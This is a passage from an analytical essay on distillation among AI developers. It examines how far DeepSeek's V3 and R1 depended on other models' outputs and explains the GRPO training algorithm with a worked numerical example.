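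Commercial developers have learned from DeepSeek in turn. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) both have designs closely based on V3. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, and Nvidia used R1's answers in the training data for its own open models. Ai2, a Seattle charity, then used some of Nvidia's published data for Olmo 3, so R1's answers reached Ai2 through Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, among other open models, to train a new model, which gives some support to the Chinese ministry's remark about American companies. Caixin Global reported that when Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August 2026, the company described using distillation throughout the model's training.

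Ai2's work has spread too, though mostly to smaller models. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 partly on preference data that Ai2 published. Microsoft gained some of Ai2's knowledge by hiring its researchers.

These exchanges are uneven. Companies with customers paid to develop the strongest teacher models, which gave the developers who learned from them a higher starting point. In return, the companies got mainly methods that reduce cost, which anyone can use but which are worth most to whoever has the most chips.

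### What a borrowed model can prove

In the equation for a developer's stock of training data, D = (ηQ + P)/μ, a developer with no users has Q = 0, so all its data comes from P, the data it buys, generates or borrows. Distillation raises P cheaply. But if the teacher learned to answer well partly from its own users, the student's P depends on the teacher's Q and would be smaller if no developer had users.

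OLMo 2 therefore shows that a developer without customers can make a useful assistant while OpenAI and Anthropic have many, but not that the field as a whole could do without customers. The low cost of training on another model's outputs likewise depends on someone else having paid to develop that model. This limitation matters much less for a public laboratory that only wants to follow the leading developers than for a project that plans to replace them or expects to lead, because such a project would have no better model to learn from.

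A developer that trains on the outputs of rivals' models is also vulnerable, because those companies can change their terms, block accounts or, as Anthropic now does, show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Open-weight models are safer to learn from because nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded, but they are less capable than the best closed models.

### What distillation cannot explain

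Defenders of DeepSeek's achievement argue that using answers from a rival's model could not have made V3 cheap to train, and they are largely right. Post-training, where DeepSeek would have used such answers most, took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. V3 was cheap mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic, neither of which depends on another model's outputs.

Text from OpenAI's models might still have made V3 better for the same number of chip-hours. V3 may have learned more per token from web pages containing this text than from ordinary pages, and its post-training data may have included more of it. DeepSeek has not said how many such pages there were. V3's low training cost per token is therefore DeepSeek's own achievement, but OpenAI's models may have contributed to its low cost for a given level of ability.

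R1's method is also hard to attribute to distillation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, a simplified form of one that OpenAI published in 2017. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's version compares the answers with each other instead, which saves the memory the second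 model would use.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step. It generated 16 answers to each question and learned from these answers, about 5.3 million in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other laboratories have since got good results with similar methods. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that he could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning, but that the other laboratories' attempts suggested DeepSeek had not needed it.

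The strongest doubt about R1-Zero concerns its starting point, the V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of R1-Zero's success to the large amount of mathematics, code and worked reasoning in V3's pretraining data, which let the model produce plausible attempts from the start. Some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models through text on the web. But the base model solved fewer than one in six AIME problems, so it had not copied R1-Zero's ability to solve more than three in four.

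DeepSeek's claim to independence is weaker for the rest of R1's behaviour. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers, judging each pair four times. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share theirs. R1 was therefore trained to answer everyday questions by V3's standards, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows where those standards came from.
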